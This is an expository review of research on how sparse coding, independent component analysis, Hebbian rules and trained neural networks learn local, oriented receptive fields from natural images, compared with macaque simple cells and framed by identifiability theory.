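Learning alternates between two steps. In the first, inference, the dictionary stays fixed and the coefficients change until the cost for the current image stops falling. Suppose there is one basis function of length 1, with coefficient a and the absolute-value penalty. Let b be the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the image and the basis function. The part of the cost that depends on a is (b − a)² + λ|a|. If b is greater than λ/2, the minimum is at a = b − λ/2, and if b lies between −λ/2 and λ/2, it is at a = 0. With λ = 0.4, an input of 1 gives a coefficient of 0.8, while an input of 0.1 gives a coefficient of 0. With many basis functions,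 each unit's input also falls when other active units with overlapping basis functions already account for the same part of the image.

The second step updates the dictionary. Each basis function changes in proportion to the average of (I − Î)·aᵢ, where Î is the reconstructed image, so an active unit's basis function gains a little of what the reconstruction missed. Larger basis functions would allow smaller coefficients, which would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting the length of each basis function to keep the variance of its coefficient constant.

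They trained 192 basis functions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They first filtered the images to roughly whiten them and remove the highest frequencies. Without whitening, squared error would have given too much weight to the strong low frequencies, and the highest frequencies contained artefacts of the square pixel grid. The basis functions started at random values and settled after about 400,000 patches.

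Most of the learned functions were localized, oriented and limited to a band of spatial frequencies, although the low-frequency ones extended further. Their bandwidth averaged 1.1 octaves and their length-to-width ratio was 1.3, compared with about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2 in simple cells. The kurtosis of the coefficients rose from 7 with random basis functions to 20 with the learned ones, at a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. Inference pushes small coefficients towards zero, which produces heavy tails even with random functions, so they are a fairer baseline than a Gaussian.

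Olshausen and Field also ran the algorithm on three artificial datasets. When they built images from a few active pixels, the algorithm learned single pixels. When they used a few gratings, it learned gratings that covered the whole patch, and when they used overlapping Gabor functions, it recovered those. Only the data changed between these tests, so the edges learned from photographs can't come from the sparsity penalty alone. The penalty does make the algorithm look for sparse components, and the sum I = Σ aᵢφᵢ makes it look for patterns that add together, although real objects hide one another.

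### Independent components

Bell and Sejnowski found similar features using a different objective. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible, so that each output gives as little information as possible about the others. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Suppose a pair of outputs takes the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often. The outputs are uncorrelated, but if the first is 1, the second must be 0. Rotating the points by 45 degrees moves them to the corners of a square whose sides are parallel to the axes. The correlation is still zero, but now neither output gives any information about the other.

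The rotated outputs in this example are independent but less sparse, since neither is ever zero. Independence and sparseness are thus different goals, although they lead to similar results for natural images. Bell and Sejnowski's method also assumes that the underlying components have heavy tails. It passes each output through an S-shaped function and adjusts the filters to maximise the joint entropy of the results, which equals the sum of their separate entropies minus the information they share. If the S-shaped function matches the cumulative distribution of the components, maximising the joint entropy removes the shared information. The function they used suits heavy-tailed components, and they noted that a method without this assumption would also find a few with light tails.

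The training data were 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four scenes with trees and leaves. The patches were first whitened with the symmetric filters, so training had to find little more than a rotation. The resulting 144 filters were localized and mostly oriented. Their outputs had an average excess kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for principal components and 4.5 for symmetric whitening. Random starting weights and patches without prior whitening gave similar filters. Other learning rules that respond to higher-order statistics also produce oriented filters. Under certain conditions, theorems guarantee that the independent components are unique apart from order and scale.

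Part of the difference between Bell and Sejnowski's model and Olshausen and Field's came from the filter applied to the images before learning. With Bell and Sejnowski's own images, most of the learned filters responded to very fine detail, and the corresponding basis functions were oriented but stretched across the patch. With Olshausen and Field's filtered photographs, Bell and Sejnowski's algorithm produced localized basis functions at several scales.

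### The comparison with monkey cells

Visual resemblance is weak evidence, because any collection of striped patches looks somewhat like a collection of simple cells. In *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells* (1998), van Hateren and van der Schaaf therefore compared the distributions of their filters' properties with published measurements of simple cells in macaque monkeys. They obtained the filters by running ICA many times on sets of about 100 consecutive photographs, drawn from a collection of 4,212 images of woods, open landscapes and towns.

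The filters matched the cells within the uncertainty on four properties: the range of spatial frequencies they respond to, the range of angles, the length of the receptive field, and the ratio of length to width. The test was lenient in two ways. The researchers rescaled the filters' lengths to fit the cells, so only the shape of the distribution of lengths counted. They also used the spread between image sets as the uncertainty of the ICA results. The uncertainty of the mean is smaller and would have made a mismatch easier to detect.

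The ICA filters did not match simple cells in preferred spatial frequency. Simple cells cover a wide range, while nearly all the filters stayed close to the highest frequency the pixels allowed. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf thought still images might be part of the problem, since a preliminary analysis of video produced many filters that preferred low spatial frequencies and responded to faster movement.

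Two further results help separate the effect of the images from that of the method. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf found clearly different filters for a set of images mostly of waterside grass and reeds and a set from inside a wood, although the pictures did not look very different at first glance. The data therefore influence the details of the filters as well as their general form. When the researchers rotated every patch by a random angle, the excess of horizontal and vertical filters shrank somewhat but persisted. Rotated patches have no preferred direction, so the remaining excess came from the square grid of pixels.

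### Receptive fields the early models missed

In 2002, Dario Ringach compared the early models with his own recordings from macaques and found that the models' learned receptive fields were too uniform. The receptive fields of real simple cells include small round blobs and patterns of many parallel stripes, as well as typical edge detectors. Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, attributed the mismatch to the kind of sparseness the models used.

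Olshausen and Field's soft penalty grows with the size of each coefficient and allows many small ones. Rehn and Sommer replaced it with a hard penalty of θ for every active unit, regardless of how active it is. In the earlier example, the penalty is then θ for the single coefficient and 4θ for the four. If the reconstruction error is half the squared difference, a coefficient a can lower the error by at most a²/2. Activating a unit can therefore lower the sum of error and penalty only if |a| exceeds √(2θ), so small non-zero coefficients become zero.

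Rehn and Sommer trained hard-penalty and soft-penalty models on whitened natural images, with three times as many units as pixels, and compared the results with 146 of Ringach's cells. The hard penalty produced blobs, edge detectors and many-striped fields in roughly the observed range, while the soft one produced mainly edge detectors. The researchers chose θ for each model to match the monkey data as closely as possible, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction made in advance. But this doesn't explain why the hard penalty did better, since they fitted both models the same way. Deleting the small coefficients from a soft code gave worse reconstructions than the hard-penalty model did with the same number of active units.

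It was still unclear whether a brain could learn such a code. In Olshausen and Field's update, the change in one connection depends on the full reconstruction, and therefore on the activity and weights of all other units. A synapse is unlikely to have that information. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons*, built a network of 1,536 spiking units in which each change depends only on quantities available at the connection or the unit itself. It has three learning rules:

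- The connection from pixel k to unit i changes in proportion to nᵢ(Xₖ − nᵢQᵢₖ), where nᵢ is the unit's spike count, Xₖ is the pixel's value and Qᵢₖ is the current weight.
- Inhibition between two units grows when the product of their spike counts exceeds p², the value expected if they fire independently at the target rate p.
- A unit's firing threshold rises when it fires more than p spikes per image and falls when it fires fewer.

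With p set to 0.05, few units are active together. When only unit i is active, its contribution nᵢQᵢₖ is the whole reconstruction at pixel k, so the local rule closely approximates the non-local one. After training on Olshausen and Field's whitened photographs, the network had small unoriented receptive fields, Gabor-like fields and long edge detectors, as macaques do. The comparison with macaques included only fields that a Gabor function could fit sensibly.

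Zylberberg and colleagues also mention that a soft absolute-value penalty can give the same qualitative variety if the model has about four times as many units as pixels, so both the form of the penalty and the number of units can affect the mixture of shapes. All these models produced localized, oriented fields, but the images alone do not determine how common those fields are or what other fields accompany them. Having more units than input dimensions also affects how the units respond. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) points out that inference in such a code uses only the basis functions needed to represent an image, so responses deviate from weighted sums of the pixels. This could explain some of the weak nonlinearities of simple cells.

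### How much efficiency orientation adds

A model can match the shapes of receptive fields even if edge detectors are not much more efficient than other filters. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured the size of the advantage (V1 is the primary visual cortex, where simple cells are found). They compared ICA with a baseline of whitening followed by a random rotation, which gives filters with no regular shape. Both were tested on patches of 7 by 7 pixels from photographs taken around Bristol. The main measure was multi-information, the sum of the outputs' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, which is zero only if the outputs are independent.

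On grey images, random whitening lowered multi-information by 3.13 bits per output compared with the raw pixels. ICA lowered it by only another 0.08 bits, or 2.4% of the total reduction. ICA's share was 3.2% for colour images, and larger patches gave about the same result. Earlier studies had reported gains of 15 to 20%, and more than 100% for colour images. Eichhorn and colleagues argue that one of these studies underestimated the effect of removing correlations because it used images already partly whitened by a filter. They could not explain the large gain for colour, although they used the same images as the study that reported it.

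Eichhorn and colleagues then fitted a model in which the probability of a whitened patch depends only on its overall contrast. This model has two adjustable numbers and treats all rotations alike, so the shape of the filters does not affect it. On grey images it beat the random-whitening model by 0.29 bits per output, compared with 0.09 for ICA. ICA assumes that its outputs are independent, but in a high-contrast patch many of them tend to be large at once. The researchers confirmed this dependence with a test. They shuffled each ICA output across patches, which made the outputs independent, and then rotated them into the random basis. The result was almost Gaussian, as expected for sums of many independent numbers. The real outputs had heavy tails in that basis, so they could not be sums of independent components.

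ICA also did worse than PCA at reconstructing pixels from a limited number of bits, as measured by squared error. For the same error, PCA needed up to 1 bit less per output. PCA's filters are orthogonal and ICA's are not, so rounding PCA's outputs produces smaller errors in the image. However, squared pixel error may be a poor measure of what an animal needs to see.

One reply to these results is that a small share of the redundancy can still matter a great deal for perception, because higher-order statistics distinguish many textures. Eichhorn and colleagues accept this point in general but note that patches generated from the ICA model looked no more natural than those generated from random whitening. Another reply is that they tested only linear codes with as many outputs as inputs, whereas the visual cortex has far more cells than incoming fibres. In response, they cite two studies that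 found no advantage for larger codes in the trade-off between bits and error. The total amount of higher-order redundancy in images is also uncertain. One estimate is a fifth of the second-order amount, and another is more than the second-order amount.

These objections don't undermine the mathematical derivation of edge detectors. ICA still had the lowest multi-information of the linear codes that Eichhorn and colleagues tested, and its filters were oriented. An algorithm that maximises independence will produce edge detectors even if the last step gains only 2 or 3%. For an animal, that gain could easily matter less than how much wiring the code requires or how well it suits later processing. Redundancy reduction is therefore a weak explanation of why evolution or development would produce orientation selectivity.

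The result also limits which learners natural images can force to develop edge detectors. These can include learners that search the possible rotations for the sparsest or most independent outputs, but not every learner that codes images nearly as efficiently as possible, because a random rotation of whitened pixels already achieves about 97% of the reduction in redundancy. Efficiency may better explain another property of simple cells, contrast gain control, which scales down a cell's response when the surrounding contrast is high. Sinz and Bethge (2008) found that gain control can remove a significant amount of redundancy from natural images.

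Sparse codes may have benefits that multi-information does not measure, such as using fewer spikes, the benefit Barlow had in mind. In a simulated recognition task, Rehn and Sommer found that their hard-penalty code needed almost ten times fewer spikes than the soft-penalty one. Both codes had oriented receptive fields, so the comparison does not show how much of the reduction depends on orientation.

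## Which image statistics make learned features local, and how much the learning rule matters

Sparse coding and ICA have different objectives, yet both learn local, oriented features from photographs. A likely reason is that their learning rules are closely related. Brito and Gerstner (2016) showed in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* that sparse coding, ICA and several models of how synapses change reduce to one kind of weight update.

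### One update behind several models

Hebbian learning is the idea that a connection strengthens when the cells on both sides of it are active together. In Brito and Gerstner's version, a neuron with inputs x and weights w has the activity y = g(w·x). Here w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, and g is the curve that relates a neuron's input current to its firing rate. Each weight changes in proportion to its own input multiplied by some function h of the neuron's activity. Merging the two functions into f(u) = h(g(u)) gives

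Δw ∝ x f(w·x).

The model rescales the weights to length 1 after every step, so learning changes only their pattern. If f is a straight line, the update depends only on correlations between inputs. If f is curved, the update also depends on higher-order statistics, and the rule is called nonlinear Hebbian learning.

Let F be the integral of f. By the chain rule, the gradient of F(w·x) with respect to w is x f(w·x), which is this update. On average, learning therefore raises the mean of F(w·x) over the inputs until it reaches a local maximum. The data affect the result only through the distribution of the filter output w·x for each possible pattern w.

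Sparse coding with a single unit fits this form. For each image, it minimizes ½|x − yw|² + λS(y), the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity. Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives y + λS′(y) = w·x, so y is a function g of w·x. With an absolute-value penalty, g is a threshold function. The gradient step for the weights is y(x − yw) = xy − y²w. The second term only shortens w, which the rescaling undoes, leaving Δw ∝ x g(w·x). In a network, each unit applies the same rule to the part of the image that the other units have not yet reconstructed.

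In ICA, the nonlinearity f is in the rule for changing weights rather than in the neuron, which is linear. Bell and Sejnowski's version corresponds to an S-shaped f with its sign reversed, and a version that maximises kurtosis has f(u) = u³.

Brito and Gerstner also derived f for a more realistic neuron. They combined a spiking model of cortical cells, which starts to fire at an input of about 0.08 nanoamperes, with a plasticity rule fitted to measurements in visual cortex. Under that rule, connections strengthen when the receiving cell fires faster than about 22 times per second and weaken when it fires more slowly. The resulting f is zero below 0.08 nanoamperes, negative between 0.08 and 0.23, and positive and rising steeply above 0.23.

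### Ten nonlinearities and their opposites

If the input statistics determine the features, very different choices of f should lead to the same receptive fields. Brito and Gerstner tested this on whitened 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images. They first took five functions from existing models: the cortical one, three from sparse coding with different penalties, and one from ICA. For each, they computed the mean of F for several fixed patterns, including random weights, waves that covered the whole patch, and a small Gabor function. The Gabor function gave the highest mean with all five.

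They then let the weights develop from random starting values, using these five functions and five more. Seven of the ten produced local, oriented fields, among them u³ and −sin u. The straight line f(u) = u was an exception because the mean of its F is half the output's variance, which whitening makes the same for every pattern. The other two exceptions, −cos u and a V-shaped curve with a flat bottom, are symmetric around zero. Their F changes sign with u, so outputs of opposite sign cancel. They would cancel completely if every image were exactly as likely as its negative. Natural images are not quite that symmetric, and these two rules learned local fields without a preferred orientation.

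To predict which functions work, Brito and Gerstner defined a selectivity index,

SI = (⟨F(l)⟩ − ⟨F(g)⟩)/σ_F,

where the angle brackets denote averages, l follows a two-sided exponential distribution, g is Gaussian, both have variance 1, and σ_F is a positive scaling factor. Edge detectors give heavy-tailed outputs on natural images, as l does, while random patterns give outputs closer to a Gaussian. A positive index therefore means that the rule favours edge detectors. With f(u) = u³, for example, F is u⁴/4. Its mean is 6/4 = 1.5 for l and 3/4 = 0.75 for g, so the index is positive.

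Reversing the sign of f also reverses the sign of the index. When Brito and Gerstner did this to the seven successful functions, the neurons learned random-looking patterns spread over the whole patch. On these images, a neuron of this kind generally learns either an edge detector or a random pattern. The learning rule determines which, mainly through the sign of its index, and the images do not. Roughly half of all possible functions have a positive index, but an ordinary S-shaped curve centred on zero does not. The cortical function has a positive index only if the input level at which connections start to strengthen is not too high. With the lower threshold at 1, this upper threshold has to be below 3.5, in units of the output's standard deviation.

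"Sparse" can mean that a single neuron's output is heavy-tailed or that activity across a population is low. In these simulations, a single neuron learned edge detectors with no other units to compete with and no restriction on how often it fired. A heavy-tailed output is therefore enough, without low population activity or a surplus of units. Brito and Gerstner conclude that spiking models such as Zylberberg and colleagues' would have learned similar fields with many other choices of neuron, so oriented fields are poor evidence that a network performs sparse coding.

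### Preprocessing, network size and five algorithms

The number of neurons affected the receptive fields more than the nonlinearity did. In networks whose units inhibit one another, sparse coding with a hard penalty produced shorter fields than the other learning rules, but going from 50 to 1,000 neurons changed the range of field shapes more than switching rules did.

The other was whitening. Brito and Gerstner repeated the simulations with Olshausen and Field's filter, which whitens an image fully when its amplitude falls as 1/f. They note that the exponent in their photographs was closer to 1.2, so the filtered images kept some extra power at low frequencies. This made small networks learn waves across the whole patch, much like principal components. Networks of 1,000 neurons also developed smaller fields, because competition drove many units away from the waves. Second-order statistics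 thus take precedence over higher-order ones unless something removes or counteracts them. The early visual pathway reduces correlations but is unlikely to remove them completely.

Brito and Gerstner therefore caution against inferring a brain's objective from the shapes of its receptive fields. This objection applies less to Rehn and Sommer's comparison of hard and soft penalties than to most comparisons, because both of their models used the same number of units and the same whitened images.

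A large empirical comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, Saxe, Bhand and colleagues (2011) compared five algorithms that learn without labels: ICA, sparse coding, sparse autoencoders, restricted Boltzmann machines (networks that learn a probability model of their inputs) and K-means (which sorts patches into clusters and uses each cluster's average as a feature). They trained about 60,000 models to find the settings that best matched recordings from animals.

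On whitened photographs, all five algorithms learned local features over a broad range of settings, and none gave a qualitatively different result from the others in any test. All five also failed to match the preferred spatial frequencies of macaque cells or to produce the small round blobs that Ringach had found. The matches are weaker evidence because the settings were fitted to the animal data, so Saxe and colleagues also chose the settings using one sense and tested them on two others. The fits became only slightly worse.

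Saxe and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the data by running the same algorithms on input from other senses. Trained on speech and natural sounds, the algorithms learned features tuned to particular frequencies and moments. For touch, volunteers in latex gloves picked up powdered objects, and the powder left on the gloves recorded the points of contact in 1,248 grasps. Most features learned from these data covered part of a single finger, whereas principal components usually spanned several. When the researchers joined two fingers of the glove and recorded new grasps, the algorithms learned features that spanned both. Similarly, training on photographs filtered to contain mostly one orientation produced an excess of features with that orientation.

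Saxe and colleagues attribute the agreement to the five algorithms' shared goal of finding a sparse representation that preserves information about the input. The comparison therefore shows that the details of a sparse learning algorithm matter little, but it can't show whether local features require sparseness.

### Local features from a task without a sparsity goal

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a network with neither a sparsity penalty nor local wiring. Each of its 100 hidden units received input from every pixel of a 28-by-28 image. They trained it to distinguish two kinds of artificial image, one with short-range correlations and one with correlations over twice that distance.

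They made the images by drawing smooth Gaussian noise z, multiplying it by a gain g, and passing each pixel through an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. With a small gain, the function is almost a straight line and the image stays Gaussian. With a large gain, most pixels are close to one of two values, so the image has light and dark regions with sharp boundaries. The statistics were the same at every position in the image.

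Ingrosso and Goldt measured how local a field is with the inverse participation ratio, IPR = Σwᵢ⁴/(Σwᵢ²)², which is 1 if a single weight is non-zero and 1/D if all D weights are equally large. After training, the network classified more than 98% of images correctly. About half of its units had local fields and responded to the long-range correlations. The others had wave-like fields and responded to the short-range correlations. In larger networks the local fields were spread over the whole image. In a one-dimensional version of the task they closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network, which shows that a network can learn local features without local filters built into its architecture.

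In a control experiment, Ingrosso and Goldt replaced each class of images with Gaussian images that had the same covariance. The network still learned the task, with slightly lower accuracy, but its receptive fields were all combinations of a few waves, and none were local. Since the architecture, task and second-order statistics were unchanged, the local fields must have come from higher-order statistics.

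The higher-order statistics took effect only after a delay. Early in training, networks trained on the sharp images and on the Gaussian ones made equally large errors, and their errors diverged at about the time local fields formed. Ingrosso and Goldt then simplified the network to one neuron whose learning depends on the covariance and the fourth-order cumulant, which is the part of the averages over four pixels that pairwise correlations do not explain. The cumulant is zero for Gaussian inputs. The neuron's field grew more local as the gain increased, but when they deleted the cumulant from the learning equation, the field did not become local at any gain.

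### The amplifier function

The simulations did not show which property of the cumulant matters or how it shapes the weights. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) answers both questions for a single neuron with the output max(w·x, 0). The neuron learns to output 1 for inputs with long-range correlations and 0 for inputs with short-range ones, by reducing its squared error. The analysis covers inputs that have the same statistics at every position, are as likely as their negatives, and have nearly independent values at distant positions.

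With Σ₁ and Σ₀ as the covariance matrices of the long-range and short-range inputs, and τ as the learning rate, the weights early in training follow

(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(Σ₁w/√(w·Σ₁w)) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w.

Each entry of Σ₁w is a weighted average of the weights around one position, because nearby inputs are correlated and distant ones are not. The function φ, which Lufkin and colleagues call the amplifier, acts on each average separately after the square root has scaled it to between −1 and 1. The last term depends only on covariances and mainly limits the overall size of the weights.

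The amplifier comes from asking how often the neuron is active when one particular input has the value X. The sum w·x consists of many weakly dependent terms, so for a given X it is approximately Gaussian, with a mean proportional to X. The probability that the sum is positive then follows from the error function, erf. Averaging over X gives

φ(a) = E[X erf(X a/√(2(1 − a²)))].

For inputs with variance 1 and kurtosis κ, expanding this formula gives φ(a) ≈ √(2/π)·[a − (κ − 3)a³/6]. If the excess kurtosis κ − 3 is zero, as for a Gaussian, there is no cubic term. If it is negative, φ rises faster than a straight line, so weights grow disproportionately where they are already large. Inputs that are always +1 or −1 have the lowest possible excess kurtosis, −2. For them, φ(0.4) is about 0.34 and φ(0.8) about 0.82, so doubling the local average multiplies the push by 2.4, compared with exactly 2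 for Gaussian inputs. A small initial advantage grows into a single bump while the last term holds the other weights down. If the excess kurtosis is positive, φ rises more slowly than a straight line and evens out such advantages, which leaves waves or nearly flat weights.

Lufkin and colleagues tested this prediction on two families of artificial inputs with adjustable kurtosis, using 30 random initializations at each setting. The inverse participation ratio was close to 1 when the excess kurtosis was clearly negative and close to 0 when it was positive, and both families followed nearly the same curve. Near zero, the outcome can't be predicted from the sign of the excess kurtosis alone, because φ can rise slowly for small local averages and fast for large ones.

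The equation also predicts where the bump appears. For chains of +1 and −1 values in which neighbours tend to agree, Lufkin and colleagues solved the equation numerically from 28 sets of starting weights and trained a neuron from the same weights. The predicted and trained peaks were at exactly the same position in 26 cases and far apart in the other two. The inputs force the field to be local but have no preferred position, so the starting weights must determine where it ends up.

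The rule held less strictly in networks with ten hidden units. With fixed output weights, the fields were local for light-tailed inputs and wave-like for heavy-tailed ones, as predicted. When the output weights were also trained, some units learned wave-like fields even from light-tailed inputs.

### Heavy-tailed inputs that give only waves

Non-Gaussian statistics are not enough to produce local fields, as elliptical distributions show most clearly. An elliptical distribution has contours of equal probability that are ellipses, or ellipsoids in higher dimensions. The Gaussian is one example, but others have very heavy tails. Lufkin and colleagues proved that, except for unusual combinations of covariances, their neuron can settle only on a sinusoid when its inputs are elliptical.

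For an elliptical distribution, the average input among those that activate the neuron is proportional to Σ₁w. The amplifier is therefore effectively linear, and the weights stop changing when c·Σ₁w = (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w for some number c. Because the statistics are the same at every position, waves are eigenvectors of both covariance matrices. A wave with eigenvalues λ₀ and λ₁ can remain in the weights only if λ₀/λ₁ = c − 1. This ratio usually differs between frequencies, so only one frequency remains.

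In one test, the inputs came from a 40-dimensional Student's t distribution with tails so heavy that the neuron's output had infinite kurtosis. The neuron still learned a sinusoid, with weights that differed from the best-fitting sine curve by less than 10%. High output kurtosis therefore does not explain why a filter is local.

This result is relevant to photographs because the contrast model that beat ICA in Eichhorn and colleagues' comparison is elliptical, so much of the heavy-tailed structure in natural images can't make features local. Local features require non-elliptical structure, such as the corners that Lee and colleagues found in the joint distributions of two filters' outputs.

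### Where ICA and a trained network part ways

ICA and the trained network respond differently to heavy-tailed inputs. Lufkin and colleagues ran ICA on artificial data in which single inputs had an excess kurtosis of 7.66, and it learned local fields. They also trained networks with ten hidden units on data from the same family. These networks learned waves when the excess kurtosis was 3.28 and local fields when it was −0.93. ICA and the networks were not given identical data, but the theory predicts even less localization for the network at 7.66 than at 3.28.

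The disagreement is easier to understand if we separate the kurtosis of single inputs from the kurtosis of a filter's output. Suppose the inputs are independent, each with variance 1 and excess kurtosis k. The output's excess kurtosis is then k times the inverse participation ratio of the weights. If k is 3.28, a filter that weights 40 inputs equally has an output excess kurtosis of only 0.08, while a filter that uses a single input has 3.28. A local filter therefore gives the least Gaussian output whether k is positive or negative. ICA maximises the departure from a Gaussian in either direction, so it finds local filters in both cases.

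Brito and Gerstner's reduction suggests why the network behaves differently. When the neuron in Lufkin and colleagues' model should output 1, the part of the update that strengthens its weights adds x whenever w·x is positive. This is nonlinear Hebbian learning in which f is a step from 0 to 1, and the mean of F is half the average absolute output. At variance 1, the average absolute output is 1 for values of ±1, about 0.80 for a Gaussian and about 0.71 for a two-sided exponential. The step function therefore has a negative selectivity index and favours light-tailed outputs. The neuron gets such an output by concentrating on a few inputs if single inputs have light tails, but if they have heavy tails, it does better by mixing many, which brings the output closer to a Gaussian. In Ingrosso and Goldt's network, the excess kurtosis of the local units' outputs did fall below zero as their fields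 formed.

The same inputs can therefore produce local or spread-out features depending on the learning rule, even though neither rule includes location. Anyone who claims that translation-invariant, non-Gaussian data force local features has to specify which departures from a Gaussian the learner favours.

### Back to photographs

After Bell and Sejnowski's symmetric whitening, even single pixels in photographs have heavy tails. If Lufkin and colleagues' rule extends to such inputs, a single neuron trained on them in a similar task would probably not develop a local field. Lufkin and colleagues did not test natural images, but according to Ingrosso and Goldt, fully connected networks trained in the usual way to classify photographs do not develop local fields without extra techniques.

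One such technique is iterative magnitude pruning, which means training a network, deleting its smallest weights, resetting the rest to their values from early in training, and repeating. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (Redman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied ten rounds of it to fully connected networks trained on small colour photographs. Each round removed 30% of the remaining weights, so 2.8% were left at the end. The surviving connections of many units formed compact local patches. In networks trained on Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance as the photographs, the surviving connections were scattered. Deleting weights at random did not produce local fields either.

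Pruning also raised the kurtosis of the units' summed inputs in almost every round. On photographs, local fields therefore came with heavier-tailed summed inputs, as in ICA, although the features differed from ICA's. In Ingrosso and Goldt's artificial task, local fields came with lighter tails. Because pruning limits the number of connections, the fields it produces depend on a resource limit as well as on the images.

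Convolutional networks show the same shift towards heavy tails. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, tracked three of them as they learned to classify photographs. The outputs of the first-layer filters were nearly Gaussian at first, but their excess kurtosis rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. In AlexNet, the network whose filters the researchers inspected, Gabor-like filters appeared at the same time. These networks were not explicitly trained for sparseness or independence, yet their first layers changed much as ICA would predict. The single-neuron theory does not explain why training favours heavy tails in these networks.

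The learning rule also affects how much data it takes to find a feature. Ricci and colleagues analysed d-dimensional inputs that are Gaussian in every direction but one, and whitened so that second-order methods can't detect that direction. FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm, needs on the order of d⁴ examples to find it. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training deep networks, needs about d³. A modified version that smooths the objective needs only about d², the limit for any efficient algorithm, provided the measure of non-Gaussianity suits the data. For d = 100, ignoring constant factors, that is 100 million, 1 million and 10,000 examples.

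Photographs are easier than this worst case. FastICA made no progress with 2d patches, but it found a non-Gaussian direction with 2d², far fewer than the theory predicts it needs. Ricci and colleagues think the strong non-Gaussianity of images compensates for the algorithm's inefficiency. With fewer examples or weaker structure, two learning rules that would eventually find the same feature could still end up with different ones.

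Work with artificial data has so far explained why learned features are local, but not why they are oriented. Lufkin and colleagues obtained fields with no preferred angle, and they suggest that explaining orientation might also require noise in the neurons. Ricci and colleagues listed as an open problem how to design artificial data from which a network learns filters that are both local and oriented.

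## When a data distribution determines a representation

Simulations can show that particular learners reach the same features, but a claim about a whole class of learners needs a proof. Researchers in identifiability theory look for such proofs. A representation is identifiable if the data and the model class determine it up to a stated set of transformations, such as reordering the units or rotating the space. Some freedom nearly always remains, because different descriptions can fit the same data. For example, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that the colours in an image can be described by red, green and blue values or by hue, saturation and brightness without changing the image. They also point out that most identifiability theorems assume infinite data and training that reaches the best possible value of the objective.

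*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims that earlier work often treated as one. Statistical identifiability means that every optimal solution gives the same representation, up to the allowed transformations. Structural identifiability means that the representation recovers the latent factors, the hidden causes that generated the data. For example, if you fit a straight line to enough data from a curve, every fit gives the same line, but that line is not the true curve.

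Statistical identifiability concerns one model class, so it can't by itself explain why a brain and an artificial network learn the same representation. Structural identifiability could, because two different learners that both recover the true causes of the data must agree. Structural identifiability needs stronger assumptions because it depends on how the world produced the data.

### Two mixed sources

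The simplest case is a linear mixture, in which each observed value is a weighted sum of independent hidden sources. Suppose there are two sources, s₁ and s₂, each with a two-sided exponential (Laplacian) distribution and variance 1, and whitening has already reduced the unknown mixture to a rotation. A filter at an angle t to the first source has the output

y = s₁ cos t + s₂ sin t.

The average of s⁴ for each source is 6, so the average of y⁴ is 6cos⁴t + 6sin⁴t + 6cos²t sin²t. Since y has variance 1 at every angle, its excess kurtosis is this average minus the Gaussian value of 3. Writing 3 as 3(cos²t + sin²t)² simplifies the result to 3(cos⁴t + sin⁴t), which is 3 at 0 degrees, about 1.9 at 30 degrees, 1.5 at 45 degrees and 3 again at 90 degrees.

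A learner that turns its filter until the kurtosis peaks therefore finds one of the sources. The peaks at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees correspond to s₁, s₂, −s₁ and −s₂, so the data do not determine the order of the sources or their signs. The scale is also arbitrary, because doubling a source and halving its weights in the mixture leaves the data unchanged.

If the two sources are Gaussian, the excess kurtosis is 0 at every angle and, as with Gaussian image patches, no other statistic can single out a rotation. Moran and Aragam (2026) express this algebraically in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*. If B is the matrix of mixing weights, z the vector of sources and P any rotation, then Bz = (BP)(Pᵀz). The rotated sources Pᵀz have the same Gaussian distribution as z, so the data fit the mixing weights B and BP equally well.

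In 1994, Pierre Comon proved the general result that a linear mixture determines its independent sources up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian. The result allows one Gaussian source because it takes at least two to create a rotation that the data cannot reveal.

Comon's theorem needs no labels, but it requires the data to be a linear mixture of independent sources. Photographs do not meet this requirement. Eichhorn and colleagues found that the outputs of ICA on natural images remain dependent. The edge filters that ICA learns may still be the best solution to its objective, but the theorem does not show that they are the causes of the images.

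### When a sparse dictionary is unique

ICA in this form finds no more sources than there are observed values. Sparse coding can find more if only a few are active at once. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, worked out when such a code is unique. They assumed each data point is a weighted sum of at most k patterns from a dictionary of m patterns. Their main requirement, the spark condition, is that two different codes with at most k active patterns never produce the same data point.

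The proof is short for k = 1. Take m data points, each a multiple of a different pattern in the dictionary. Suppose a second dictionary of m patterns also reproduces each point with one active pattern. Two points can't use the same new pattern, because they would then be multiples of each other, which the spark condition rules out. The two dictionaries are therefore the same apart from order and scale.

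For larger k, the data have to cover the possible combinations of active patterns. Hillar and Sommer proved that k + 1 random examples of every combination are enough, with probability one. With 10 patterns and 2 active at a time, there are 45 combinations, so 135 examples suffice. With 192 patterns, the size of Olshausen and Field's dictionary, and 10 active at a time, the formula gives more than 10¹⁷ examples. Computer experiments suggest that far fewer are needed, but how many is an open problem.

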